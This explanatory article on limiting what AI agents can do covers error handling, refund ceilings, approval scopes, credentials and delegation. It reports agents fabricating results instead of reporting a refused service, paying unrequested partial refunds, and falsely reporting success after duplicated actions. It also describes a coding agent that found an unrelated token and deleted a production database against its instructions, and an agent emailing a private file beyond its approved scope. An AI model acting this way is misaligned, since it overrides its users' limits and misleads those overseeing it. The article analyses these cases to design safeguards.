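Nearly all of the improvement came from the list of valid commands. Ordinary prose worked about as well as structured data. Business software offers more choices than a text game, so the effect may not be the same size there. The approach is easy to apply to the 12 rejected orders, though, because the error can list the customer's other orders in the case and let the agent check which one has two charges.

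Error messages that help an agent correct its request can also weaken a rule meant to stop the agent. Caldeira's demonstration includes a transfer of $12,500 that requires a compliance code. One version of the tool returns only "transfer rejected", which leaves the agent stuck. The other names the missing field, and the agent copies the code from its instructions and succeeds. Caldeira published the code in the schema to keep the demonstration simple, and says that a real system should verify the authorisation on the server instead. If an error message included the code, entering it would no longer prove that anyone had approved the transfer.

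A rejection should therefore make clear whether the agent can fix the problem. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) gave a coding agent tasks in which a data service refused access. With ordinary error messages, two models reported the problem in only 67% and 50% of runs. In the rest, they wrote a results file anyway, which had to contain made-up data. When the software restated the error in a new message with an instruction to stop and tell the user, the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs. The test covered only six tasks per model, but the failure is serious because the user would have received invented results instead of an error.

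For mistakes that the agent can fix, a few retries are usually enough. An add-on in Google's agent software allows three. In a smaller test by Ray and Goyal, raising the limit from four attempts to eight solved no additional games when the model received only the original error message. Caldeira recommends setting a fixed limit and blocking the agent from resubmitting identical arguments. When the agent reaches the limit, the harness should report the failure to a person as a problem to solve, not a request to approve.

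These retries are safe because the harness rejected the call before anything happened. Retrying after a timeout may not be, because the refund may have gone through without a confirmation arriving. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) found that agents repeated fewer actions when software checked the outcome before allowing a retry. The refund validator does something similar. It would reject a repeated refund because the order would no longer have two open charges.

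That check fails if the first refund is still being processed. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine models in simulated services such as billing and email. Leading models told to act exactly once duplicated the action in 0.5% of cases when it had finished and only the confirmation was missing. They duplicated it in 56% of cases when it was still in progress, because they found no trace of it and tried again. The best remedy was an idempotency key, a label that stays the same across attempts so the service performs the action only once. Offering keys for every action that changed data cut duplicates from 28% to 4%. The shop could build the key from the case and the order number.

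Without such a key, a reviewer could approve one refund and the customer could receive two. The reviewer and the agent might both miss the duplicate, because the agents in Li's tests reported success in 90% of the cases where they had duplicated an action.

### Signs that validation is failing

The validator can also accept a refund that the shop doesn't owe. If a customer paid for an order in two instalments, the ledger shows two open charges, and the validator would treat the second as a duplicate. Requiring both charges to be for the same amount and made within minutes of each other would prevent most of these errors. The shop will probably discover such gaps only by comparing a sample of accepted refunds with the full customer records, because wrongly accepted refunds don't appear in a log of rejected calls.

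Free text can also carry instructions. The schema limits the refund note to 200 characters, but that is enough for "also refund this customer's other orders". The note does no harm if it is only stored, but if a clerk or another agent acts on it, the instruction has bypassed every check on the order numbers. The Slack rule in Progent has a similar gap, since it fixes the recipient but allows any message. Developers can remove text fields that the tool doesn't need, replace them with a list of permitted values, or make sure nothing downstream treats the text as an instruction.

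Rules can also be too strict. If the shop's older order numbers had only six digits, the schema would reject legitimate refunds, and a frustrated employee might give the agent direct database access. Wang and colleagues argue that blocking legitimate actions without an explanation erodes users' trust, but they don't measure how often users respond by switching the protection off. AWS recommends an alarm for unusually high rates of validation failure, which can indicate an attack or a badly configured rule. If most of the rejected calls are legitimate, the shop should correct the pattern before its staff work around it.

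## Setting ceilings on amount, number and total

Even a good validator sometimes accepts a refund that the shop doesn't owe. A ceiling on how much money the agent can pay out, or on how many payments it can make, limits the cost of such mistakes without anyone having to know which refunds are wrong.

### Ceilings for one action and for many

A ceiling can apply to one action, a batch, a job or a period. In the invented example, an action is one refund, a batch is the refunds that a single approval covers, and the job is the whole billing case. A period could be any seven days and would include refunds from every job. Each ceiling can limit the amount of money or the number of actions. Limiting the number is often more useful for actions with no obvious price, such as sending emails or deleting files.

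Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, express the ceiling for one action as a formula. An agent may carry out an action without a person's approval only if

*v*(*a*) ≤ *κ*(*s*)

An action *a* goes to a person if the size of its consequence, *v*(*a*), is greater than *κ*(*s*), the ceiling for agent *s* in a given setting. Both are usually measured in money. If the ceiling is $100, the agent can pay a $34 refund by itself, but a person decides on a $150 refund. For actions without a price, Aldridge and Krawciw suggest a severity scale that each institution defines for itself.

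The formula deliberately leaves out the model's confidence because an agent can be confident and still misunderstand what a customer wants. Aldridge and Krawciw would give a lower ceiling to an agent that acts alone than to one that only drafts actions for a person to confirm. They want someone outside the team that builds the agent to share control of the ceiling.

*κ*(*s*) only determines when a person has to decide, and that person can approve a refund of any size. Soft limits have the same weakness, so only a hard limit still holds when the reviewer makes a mistake.

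A ceiling on each action doesn't restrict the total. Suppose that the shop's average order is $34. Refunding all 61,000 orders would then cost about $2.1 million, and a $500 ceiling on each refund might not stop a single one. Aldridge and Krawciw therefore add a cumulative ceiling, *K*(*s*):

sum of *v*(*a*) over the last *Δ* ≤ *K*(*s*)

*Δ* is a length of time, such as seven days. If the agent's actions in that time add up to more than *K*(*s*), it has to stop acting alone until people have reviewed what happened. Aldridge and Krawciw propose both ceilings but don't test them on a working agent. In support, they cite a ruling that held Air Canada liable for what its chatbot told a customer. A ceiling on payments wouldn't have prevented that, because the chatbot made a promise and paid nothing.

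An older failure in share trading is better evidence for a cumulative ceiling, although it didn't involve an AI agent either. On 1 August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital was processing 212 small customer orders when its software began sending millions of orders to the market. According to the SEC, the US markets regulator, more than 4 million trades went through in 45 minutes. They averaged only about 100 shares each, but they left Knight holding a net $3.5 billion in 80 stocks, along with large bets against 74 others. The SEC found that Knight's risk controls could not block orders that took the firm as a whole past its capital threshold. Knight also had no check comparing the orders leaving its router with those coming in, though even a rough count would probably have revealed the problem.

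### The Citigroup order of May 2022

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London business meant to sell shares worth $58 million but entered an order for $444 billion. No AI agent was involved; a person typed the order and a conventional trading algorithm carried it out. The bank had hard limits, soft limits and a final confirmation screen, but part of the order still reached the market.

Two British regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), fined the bank a total of £61.6 million. Their *Final Notices* (2024) describe the morning almost minute by minute.

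The trader wanted to sell a basket (a group of shares traded together) that followed a European stock index. The order screen had one field for the basket's value in dollars and another for the number of index units. The trader typed 58 million into the field for units. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the system created orders in 349 stocks worth $444 billion in total.

Another field normally displayed the basket's value and should have exposed the mistake, but a data feed was down that morning and the system used a price of −1 instead. The field therefore showed −58,000,000, which looked like the number the trader expected. Other fields on the screen showed the correct total, but the trader didn't check them.

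At 8:56, an alert appeared with 711 warnings, but only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. The PRA counted 65 warnings from hard limits, and the rest came from soft limits. The trader could cancel the whole order or click "Override soft warnings", and chose the override without reading the full list. One soft limit, set at $100 million, applied to the value of the whole basket, and the order was more than 4,000 times larger. The missing data had also affected this warning, which was at the bottom of the list and gave no figure, only a message that the system could not find the total.

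The hard limits applied to each stock separately, at $2 billion or 200 million shares. They stopped 58 orders worth $248 billion. The other 291 orders were each small enough to pass but totaled about $196 billion. The trader clicked "OK" on a second window that displayed this total, which was more than 3,000 times what the trader had intended.

Controls in the next system rejected 7 more orders and later suspended 242, but the algorithm had already begun to sell. Colleagues covering for the usual monitoring desk received 284 alerts about unusually large orders and didn't escalate them. The trader eventually noticed a strange figure in a risk report, found the mistake and cancelled the order at 9:10. By then the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares. It was designed to spread the sale over the day, which probably kept it from selling much more. One European index fell by just over 4% within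 five minutes, and the bank lost $48 million.

The London desk had no hard limit on the value of a whole basket. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had introduced one in 2013, and the FCA concluded that the same control in London would have prevented the incident. The limit didn't need to be precise, because New York's $4 billion was about 70 times the order the trader meant to place but less than a hundredth of the one the trader entered. Citigroup added a $4 billion limit in London 11 days after the incident.

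When it announced its fine, the FCA criticised the alert because the trader could override it without scrolling through the warnings. A shorter alert would have been better but might not have been enough, because the trader also approved the second window, which plainly showed a single, wildly wrong total. The soft limit also let the order continue when missing data prevented the system from working out the order's size. If software can't calculate the total that a limit applies to, it should refuse the action.

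### A refund limit tested on six models

Stettler, Girardet and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested a hard limit on refunds by AI agents. They work for the company that makes Skilder, the product they tested. Skilder gives each agent access to tools according to its role. The experiment used a simulated version of Skilder and invented customer data.

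In each trial, a user asked the agent for an immediate refund of $1,200 for a business customer. The agent's support role allowed refunds of at most $500 per call. The correct response was to pay nothing and escalate the request. Each setup had 60 trials, ten for each of six models.

| Setup | Agent followed the workflow | Software enforced the $500 limit |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with every tool | 3 of 60 | No |
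| A coordinator with four specialist agents | 57 of 60 | No |
| A coordinator with only the support specialist | 54 of 60 | No |
| Skilder | 48 of 60 | Yes |

The single agent with every tool paid a refund in 54 of its 60 trials. The specialist agents did much better, and they followed the workflow more often than the agents using Skilder. But only the models' own judgement kept the specialists from paying the full $1,200.

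In 60 trials with Skilder, no refund above $500 went through. The models attempted such a refund only once, and the software blocked it, so the experiment shows little about how the limit would hold up under repeated attempts or attacks.

In three of the 12 failures with Skilder, the agent paid nothing but didn't complete the escalation or tell the user about it. In the other nine, the agent paid a partial refund of $500, which was within the limit. But nobody had asked for a partial refund, the customer hadn't agreed to one, and the workflow required the agent to leave the decision to someone with more authority. The agents probably took the figure from the limit, which appeared in their role's instructions. The support specialist also paid $500 in six trials, without any enforced limit, so knowing the number may be enough to make an agent treat it as an allowance.

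A lower ceiling would only have made the partial refunds smaller. Stettler and colleagues suggest preventing them with a rule that depends on the state of the case, such as whether a manager's authorisation has been recorded. They tested a similar rule in another scenario, where the agent had to open a ticket and offer the customer two alternatives before paying a refund. Agents paid too early in 32 of 90 trials without the rule and in none of 60 trials with it, although the software had to block attempts in 20 of those 60. In 14 of those 20 trials, the agent went on to complete a valid refund. This test is stronger evidence for enforcement than the refund-limit test because the software blocked far more attempts.

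The invented shop avoids partial refunds differently, by having its validator take each amount from the ledger, so the agent can't pay $500 of a larger duplicate charge. Without such a check, a limit of $500 per call would also let an agent pay $1,200 in three calls.

### Counting money instead of refunds

Suppose the shop limits its refund tool, but the agent can also issue store credit. If the harness refuses a $600 refund, the agent might give the customer a $600 credit instead, even if it isn't trying to evade the limit. A credit is a reasonable way to help a customer, and the error message only ruled out a refund.

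Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, calls a similar problem "approval evasion". If a rule requires approval for one named action, an agent can reach the same result through an action that the rule doesn't mention. Tallam therefore attaches approval to the capability that the agent needs, whichever tool it uses. By the same reasoning, the shop should set a single ceiling on the total money it gives up across all tools.

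Spending moved from one form to another in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), in which an AI agent ran a small shop in Anthropic's office. The agent gave customers too many discounts. Partly to stop this, Anthropic added a manager, which was another AI model with instructions rather than a hard limit. The number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Anthropic doesn't report what each was worth, so the shop may still have given away less overall. Even so, anyone who counted only discounts would have overestimated the improvement.

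A shared total needs a value for each kind of action. The shop could count refunds and store credits at face value, discounts at the amount taken off the price, and free replacements at their retail price. This overstates some costs, since customers don't spend all their credit, but an overestimate makes the ceiling stricter. The harness should refuse any new tool that can cost the shop money until someone has decided how to count it.

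Some effects don't belong in this total. If an agent sends a customer's address to the wrong person, the shop pays nothing in refunds. The shop could cap the number of messages, but it also has to restrict who can receive them.

### Keeping the total accurate

The basic check for a cumulative ceiling is to add the new amount to the running total and compare the sum with the limit. *APEX* (2026), a payment system for agents, blocks any payment that would bring the agent's spending that day above its daily budget.

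A ceiling on the total is harder to enforce when requests overlap. Suppose the shop's agent has paid out $30,000 of a $45,000 ceiling and has two batches of $9,000 awaiting approval. If the software counts only completed payments, each batch would bring the total to $39,000, so both pass. Together they would bring it to $48,000, which is over the ceiling. To prevent this, the software has to reserve each batch's amount against the ceiling before it asks for approval, and release it if the reviewer says no.

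*AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for agents, counts such reservations towards daily, weekly and monthly limits. These limits are rolling, so the daily one covers the previous 24 hours rather than the calendar day. Otherwise an agent could spend one day's budget just before midnight and another just after.

AESP also lets an agent have several spending policies and approves a payment if any one of them allows it. That makes sense for separate budgets with separate suppliers, but a looser policy can allow a payment that a stricter one would block. A ceiling on the total has to apply to every payment, including those that another rule allows.

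Budgets can also multiply when an agent passes work to other agents. If three helpers each receive a copy of the shop's $45,000 budget, together they can pay out $135,000. *Token Budgets* (2026), which catalogues 63 cases of agents exceeding their budgets, describes a way to prevent such copying in the programming language Rust. The Rust compiler, which checks code before it can run, rejects any code that copies a budget or spends the same one twice.

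*Concordat* (2026), a system for coordinating agents, subtracts each helper's share from the budget of the agent that assigns the work. An early version accepted negative shares, so an agent could increase its own budget by assigning one to a helper, until the developers fixed the mistake. A ceiling on total refunds has the same weakness, since a refund of −$5,000 would make room for another $5,000 unless the software rejected it.

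Good performance during a job shouldn't raise an agent's ceiling. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) argues that only a new grant from the user should do so, because an agent can influence the evidence about its own performance. The shop's agent might also pay 300 refunds correctly and then make mistakes on the next 300.

### Choosing the shop's numbers

The shop sets four ceilings for the billing case:

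| Ceiling | Applies to | Above the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | One refund | The refund needs its own approval |
| $500 | One refund | The harness refuses the refund |
| $10,000 | One batch | The harness refuses the batch |
| $45,000 | The whole job | The harness refuses further refunds |

The $100 and $500 ceilings come from past data. Suppose the shop paid 20,000 refunds last year. About 97% were for $100 or less, and the largest was $460. With a $100 threshold, a person reviews each of the unusual 3% separately, while the others can share an approval. In the billing case, 36 of the 1,200 refunds are above $100, few enough to check one at a time.

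The $500 hard limit is slightly above the largest refund of the year. A request for more is probably a mistake, so the harness refuses it. If such a refund is correct, an employee can pay it through the shop's ordinary payment system. The reviewer can't make an exception at the approval gate, since Citigroup's trader made two bad decisions in a row at a similar step.

The batch ceiling depends on how much the shop can afford to lose. Participants in Anthropic's experiment missed most of the planted dangerous commands, so the shop should assume that a reviewer will sometimes approve a bad batch. Its owner decides that losing $10,000 would hurt, but the shop could still pay its staff and suppliers, so she sets the ceiling there. The 1,164 refunds of $100 or less total $35,400, so they need at least four batches, each with about 300 refunds.

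To set the job ceiling, the shop needs an estimate of what it owes. Its payment processor's records show that the billing error overcharged customers by $40,800, an average of $34 each. Adding about 10% for overcharges found later gives $45,000. The estimate has to come from somewhere other than the agent, because the agent would have proposed a budget of $2.1 million to match its request for all 61,000 orders.

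The shop also knows how many customers the error affected, so it can cap the job at 1,200 refunds. This cap would stop an agent from paying thousands of very small refunds that total less than $45,000.

The harness can apply the four money ceilings with a short function:

```python
def reserve(job, amounts):
    if any(not 0 < amount <= 500 for amount in amounts):
        return "refused: each refund must be above $0 and at most $500"
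    if len(amounts) > 1 and max(amounts) > 100:
        return "refused: request refunds above $100 one at a time"
    total = sum(amounts)
    if total > 10_000:
        return "refused: batch exceeds $10,000"
    with job.lock:
        if job.paid + job.reserved + total > 45_000:
            return "refused: job would exceed $45,000"
        job.reserved += total
    return "reserved: waiting for approval"
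```

The lock lets only one request through at a time, so two batches can't both reserve the last of the budget. After a payment, the harness moves the amount from `reserved` to `paid`. If a payment times out, the money should stay reserved until the harness confirms whether the payment went through. The harness also has to add store credits and discounts for the same case to these two figures.

Even with these ceilings, the agent could send $45,000 to the wrong customers if the validator and the reviewers missed the mistake.

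### Ceilings that are too low or too high

Lowering the threshold for individual approval from $100 to $50 might raise the number of separate requests in the billing case from 36 to 180. Nearly all would be for correct refunds, and the reviewer would probably read each one less carefully. Reducing the batch ceiling to $1,000 would cut the maximum loss from one bad approval by 90%, but the smaller refunds would then need at least 36 batches instead of four. A hard limit that is too low blocks legitimate refunds, and employees who run into it every day may ask for a much higher one or stop using the agent for refunds.

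A ceiling that is too high can go unnoticed for years because it never blocks anyone. Citigroup's hard limit of $2 billion per stock was about 12,000 times the average stock order in the basket the trader intended. After the incident, the bank reduced the limit to $250 million.

The shop can test its ceilings by running last year's refunds through them. This shows how many legitimate refunds each ceiling would have blocked or escalated, and whether it would have stopped any known mistakes. Past data are better at revealing ceilings that are too low than ceilings that are too high, because a small shop may never have had a disastrous refund error, and its records can't show how large one might be. The shop still has to base the batch ceiling on the loss it can bear.

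European trading firms face similar requirements. In February 2026, the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, published guidance for the national authorities that supervise algorithmic trading. According to a summary by the law firm CMS, *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, hard limits are mandatory and soft limits are strongly recommended. Deloitte's *Mind the gaps* adds that firms should support their limits with quantitative evidence and check cumulative totals, so that nobody can avoid a limit by splitting a large order.

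Ceilings also need review after conditions change. Citigroup had a control that suspended trading in a stock if its price moved by more than 5% after an order arrived. The bank raised the threshold to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and didn't review it again until after the May 2022 incident. The FCA found that the old setting would have suspended more of the mistaken orders. If the shop raises a ceiling for a busy season, it should set a date for the software to restore the old one.

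## Limiting which resources an approval covers and for how long

The shop's ceilings limit how much the agent can pay out, but not who receives the money or how long the agent may keep paying. The scope of an approval sets those limits. They matter most for a standing permission, such as "always allow", because it also covers later calls that the reviewer hasn't seen.

### What "always allow" permits

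*Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has to answer a customer's question about a product. To find the price, it calls a file-search tool on the folder `/project/sales/`. The user is tired of prompts and clicks "Always Allow". Later in the task, the agent calls the same tool on `/home/`, which holds the user's personal files. The harness checks only whether the user has approved the tool, so the search runs without a prompt. The agent then uses an email tool, which the user had also approved, to send a sensitive file from that directory to someone outside the company.

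The user saw a request to search one folder, but the permission covered the tool with any arguments, including other folders. Similarly, if a tool can both list and delete files, a user who approves a listing also approves later deletions. Claude Code lets users restrict such a permission to one project, but Li and colleagues point out that this controls when the permission applies, not where the tool can search.

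In this example, the agent's plan changed and the permission was broad enough to allow the new plan. Nobody attacked the agent or tricked the user. Salerno and colleagues conclude from their interviews and survey that boundaries should stay in place when an agent's plan changes, and that permission systems should separate what an agent may do from what the user asked it to do.

### How ConLeash compares a call with earlier approvals

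Li and colleagues built ConLeash, a program that sits between an agent and its tools and ties each approval to a boundary. It reduces every call to four properties:

- **Input location**: where the data comes from, such as one file, a folder or the whole computer.
- **Output destination**: where the data goes, such as the agent's own working text, the local disk or the public internet.
- **Sensitivity**: whether the data is private or derives from private data.
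- **Effects**: whether the call reads, writes, deletes or runs code.

An earlier approval covers a new call only if all four properties of the call lie within the approved boundary. In symbols, with *φ* for the new call and *φ*′ for the approved boundary:

*φ* ⊑ *φ*′ ⟺ (*l*ᵢ ⊑ *l*ᵢ′) ∧ (*l*ₒ ⊑ *l*ₒ′) ∧ (*τ* ⊑ *τ*′) ∧ (*E* ⊑ *E*′)

The letters stand for input location, output destination, sensitivity and effects, and ⊑ means "lies within". For example, a file lies within its folder, which lies within the computer. Reading lies within "reading and writing", but not the other way round.

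Suppose the user has approved reading ordinary files from `/project/sales/` into the agent's working text. When the agent opens a price list in that folder, the call runs without a prompt because the file is within the approved folder, the destination is the same, the data isn't sensitive, and the only effect is reading. If the agent then searches `/home/`, the destination and effect still match, but `/home/` isn't within the sales folder. ConLeash prompts the user because a single mismatch is enough to require a new approval.

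A call can also fail the test inside an approved folder if the file is more sensitive than the approval allows. In one of the researchers' test cases, the agent reads a settings file called `.env`, a kind of file that often contains passwords.

For a file at `/project/src/lib/utils.py`, the prompt lets the user approve access to that file, everything in `lib`, or everything under `src`. The choice becomes a rule for later calls. Users can also set prohibitions in plain language, such as never sending files from outside `/project/` to external recipients, and later approvals can't override them. ConLeash tracks sensitive data as it moves, so a compressed copy of a private file still counts as private. In the sales example, the user would get a prompt before the agent searched `/home/`. Even if they approved the search, the prohibition would block the email.

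A language model labels each call with the four properties. Fixed logic then does the comparison, as in Progent, but a wrong label can still produce a wrong decision. Labelling took 4.69 seconds per call in the tests, while the comparison took 8.2 milliseconds, so a practical version would have to store and reuse labels.

### How well ConLeash detects a wider request

Li and colleagues tested ConLeash on 984 sequences of tool calls, containing 3,538 calls in total. It let 98.3% of the harmless calls through without a prompt and caught 99.4% of the calls that went beyond an approval or broke a prohibition. Most of its misses involved prohibitions that its rule language can't express. For example, it couldn't enforce "never add external attendees to calendar events" because it had no way to tell internal email addresses from external ones.

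A language model wrote the traces behind these percentages, and the researchers worked out the correct answers by simulating ConLeash's own procedure. High scores therefore show that the software applies its rules consistently, but not that the rules match what users would want.

A second test used 50 real sessions from six developers. By the researchers' count, 291 of the 1,435 tool calls went beyond what the developer had approved. ConLeash detected 278 of them, and an "always allow" permission detected none. Claude Code's auto mode, which is designed to judge whether a call is dangerous in itself, stopped 6. In one session, it let the agent delete a folder in a project the developer had not opened to it, because deleting local files is often fine.

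Not all of the 291 calls were harmful, and developers probably wanted many of them. On these figures, ConLeash would have prompted a developer five or six times in a session of about 29 calls, which is far fewer than prompting for every call but could still cause approval fatigue.

In one study, 16 people each supervised three recorded tasks with ConLeash and three with ordinary "Allow", "Deny" and "Always Allow" buttons. They chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with the ordinary buttons. Every lasting permission given through ConLeash had a boundary, so the higher rate is less worrying than it would normally be. Before the study, 13 participants had said they used "Always Allow" just to get rid of prompts. That habit will do less damage if the button covers one folder. Fifteen participants preferred ConLeash, but the study was small and used recorded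 tasks, so it can't show how they would use it after a month.

### Rules that people write in advance

ConLeash builds its rules from decisions about particular calls, but a system can also ask people for rules before the agent starts. Yan's study tested this approach as well as approval of every action, for which the results appear above. All 113 participants supervised the same simulated day, in which an agent sorted email, arranged a trip to the airport and finished the travel plans.

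The task required 11 of the day's 18 actions, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport and deleting a duplicate itinerary. The other 7 were overreach: calling the airport, buying $12 travel insurance, buying a $25 lounge pass, deleting an old timesheet, reading bank transactions, reading private messages and announcing the trip publicly.

Yan compared three designs:

| Design | People | How it worked | Average prompts | Overreach blocked |
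|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | 34 | Participants decided on all 18 actions | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| Automatic review | 44 | A model allowed 8 actions and sent 10 to the participant, including all 7 overreaching ones | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Standing rules | 35 | Participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The categories were spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Participants with standing rules blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than those who approved each action (95% confidence interval 8 to 32 points), after adjustment for the order of the actions. The difference between standing rules and automatic review was smaller and less certain.

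Most of the rules left the decision to the participant, with 114 of the 140 set to "ask", 16 to "never" and 10 to "allow". The 35 participants faced 245 overreaching actions in total. "Never" rules blocked 31, "allow" rules let 15 run, and "ask" rules sent 199 back to the participants. They approved 133 of those, which made up most of the 148 overreaching actions that ran.

Participants with standing rules approved 67% of the overreaching actions they saw, compared with 40% among those who approved everything by hand. Some of this difference is a selection effect, because people who strongly objected to an action could choose "never" and wouldn't see a prompt. But selection can't explain all of it, because 60% of the overreaching actions still ran even when every automatic block is counted as a refusal. Perhaps people who had written rules felt they had already taken precautions. Yan's data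 aren't enough to tell whether this is true, though participants in all three groups reported feeling in control.

Choosing "ask" was understandable, because "never" rules also blocked actions that the task required, 11 of them across all categories. A "never" rule on deletion, for example, would have kept the old timesheet but stopped the agent from removing the duplicate itinerary. Michael and Roesner give a similar example, in which a rule that allows passport details to go only to recognised airlines blocks a user from booking through a specialist travel service. For private information, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". Every action in that category during the simulated day was overreach, so "never" would have blocked nothing the task required, but participants could not have known that in advance.

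Yan recruited extra people for the standing-rules group after the random assignment had ended. Excluding them gave a similar result but left only 16 people in the group.

### Why the two studies are compatible

The apparent success of standing permissions in ConLeash and their apparent failure in Yan's study are based on different measures. Li and colleagues count a call as caught when the software prompts the user or blocks the call, while Yan counts an action as blocked only if it doesn't run. A harmful action that the user approves when prompted therefore counts as a success under Li and colleagues' measure and a failure under Yan's.

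If ConLeash asked reviewers to approve 99.4% of overreaching calls, and reviewers refused 59.6% of those, about 59% of overreaching calls would be stopped. The two rates come from different tasks, so this result is only an illustration. Even perfect detection would raise it by less than half a percentage point, so any further improvement has to come from better decisions by reviewers or from rules that don't need a reviewer.

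The rules also differed in scope. Each participant in Yan's study had to choose one answer for all deletions before seeing any of them, whereas a ConLeash user sees an actual request and chooses whether the agent may keep reading one folder. Yan suggests that software could use repeated approvals to propose a narrow rule, such as allowing messages to one recipient while still asking about new recipients.

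Software could also try to predict what a user would decide. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, studied 205 people's choices about sharing data and found that they often gave agents too much access or too little. A model trained on these choices predicted them with 85.1% accuracy. But even a perfect prediction would only reproduce the user's choice, and in Yan's study users often chose to allow overreach.

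### Credentials and sandboxes

Credentials and sandboxes can still limit an agent when a reviewer approves the wrong thing or the agent gets around the approval gate. A credential is a key or token that a service accepts as proof of authority, and the service can refuse any request the credential doesn't permit. A sandbox is an isolated environment that restricts which files a program can open and which network addresses it can contact.

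On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. The agent was running in Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent was working in the staging environment, a separate copy for testing, when it hit a problem with a credential. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the database. It then searched for a token and found one in an unrelated file.

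PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains, but it gave access to everything in the account. With a single request, the agent deleted the production volume and its backups. Crane says this took nine seconds. The most recent backup he could still use was three months old. The next morning, rental firms had customers at the counter whose bookings had disappeared. Railway later recovered the data.

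The project's instructions told the agent not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them. The agent later listed the rules it had broken. Crane calls this a confession, but a list written after the event may not explain why the agent acted. The list is still consistent with the case of Yue's inbox, where an instruction in the prompt failed to stop the deletion.

A reviewer might not have stopped it either. The request identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits, which didn't show that it held production data. Someone who knew the agent was working in staging would probably have assumed the volume was in staging too.

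A narrower token could have protected the database even if no one noticed the mistake. Crane complains that Railway's tokens had no scopes at all. But Abdelwahab, giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, lists tokens for a whole account, a workspace or a single project, and the project tokens can be limited to one environment. He concedes that the token creation process didn't make the choice obvious, and that the easiest route gave more access than the work required.

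With a token for staging alone, the agent could not have deleted the production volume. But these three kinds of token all allow the same operations on whichever resources they cover. If PocketOS needed to manage domains in production, a token for that environment might still have let the agent delete the database. Crane therefore wants tokens that also specify the operation, so that one made for domains can change only domains.

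Railway's main fix was to add a 48-hour delay to deletions that software requests directly, which used to take effect immediately. Its website already held deletions for 48 hours so that customers could undo them. Railway also offers agents a connection with a fixed set of tools and short-lived tokens for projects the user picks. An agent can still misuse a tool it is allowed to call, so Abdelwahab's claim that this connection makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue" is too strong.

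A sandbox could have stopped the deletion earlier. The agent wouldn't have found the token if the sandbox had contained only the files for the staging task, and it couldn't have used the token if the sandbox had blocked connections to Railway. Some products already combine sandboxes with approval settings. Yan notes that OpenAI's Codex does this with an operating-system sandbox. But a sandbox doesn't protect the files inside it, and it doesn't screen the requests an agent sends to the outside services it allows.

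The invented shop keeps its money with a payment processor, so the processor's key matters more than the sandbox for protecting that money. The harness should hold the key where the agent can't read it, and the key should allow refunds of existing charges but no other transfers. If the agent wrote a script that skipped the approval gate, the processor would reject the script's requests because they would lack the key.

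### Passing a permission to another agent

An agent can also gain access by handing work to another agent. Suppose the shop's support agent may refund only the orders in the billing case, but it passes the job to a billing agent that can refund any order. If the billing agent uses its own credential, the support agent's limit no longer applies. *Concordat* and similar systems prevent agents from multiplying a budget by delegating work, and limits on which resources an agent can access need the same protection.

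*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes how the limit on an approval gets lost when one agent passes a request to another. The first agent summarises the user's request and passes on only part of it. The second agent then calls a tool with a credential that identifies the software but not the user. The service accepts the credential and cannot check what the user authorised.

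Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, gives a formula for the scope that remains after a handover:

*S*₁ ⊓ *S*₂ = (*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂, *D*₁ ∩ *D*₂, *X*₁ ∪ *X*₂)

*S*₁ is the first agent's scope and *S*₂ is the scope the second agent's role normally allows. *R* stands for resources, *A* for types of action, *D* for classes of data and *X* for prohibited combinations, such as reading a confidential document and then emailing someone outside. The second agent gets only the resources, actions and data that both scopes allow, and it must follow the prohibitions in both.

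For example, the support agent may be allowed to look up and refund 1,200 orders and message their customers, while the billing agent may be allowed to look up and refund any order and change payment details. The billing agent ends up with only the permissions they share, so it can look up and refund those 1,200 orders but can't message customers or change payment details. Software outside the agents has to calculate these shared permissions, because an agent that set its own scope could set it too wide.

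Each handover can only remove access, so no agent in a long chain can have more access than the first. Muruaga proves this for the resources that a compromised agent could reach, provided that each agent also inherits the record of what the others have spent. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) has a similar proof and lists conditions that developers can easily miss. The credential has to contain the actual limits, not just a label such as "refunds", and the program that checks it has to be able to evaluate those limits. Agents that share a budget also have to reserve money from it one at a time, as the shop's lock ensures.

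Cancelling a permission should also cancel every permission derived from it. *AGENTCAP* (2026) rechecks the whole chain of permissions every time an agent uses one. If the shop cancels the support agent's permission, the billing agent's next refund fails, but refunds already sent are unaffected.

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes two common ways to issue the narrower credential. A central server can issue one on request, or the holder of a token can restrict it further without contacting the issuer. A central server gives the shop one place to record and cancel permissions, which suits a business with two agents. Tokens that the holder can restrict are more useful when agents from several companies work together.

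The designs are more developed than the evidence for them. Muruaga tested the full system on the AgentDojo benchmark by inserting malicious calls directly into an agent's work. The system cut the rate of data theft from between 75% and 100% to zero, but it also reduced the share of legitimate tasks completed by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in another. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* finds that the proposals agree on narrowing scope at each handover, but describes this as an intuition shared by a few early sources, not a settled consensus.

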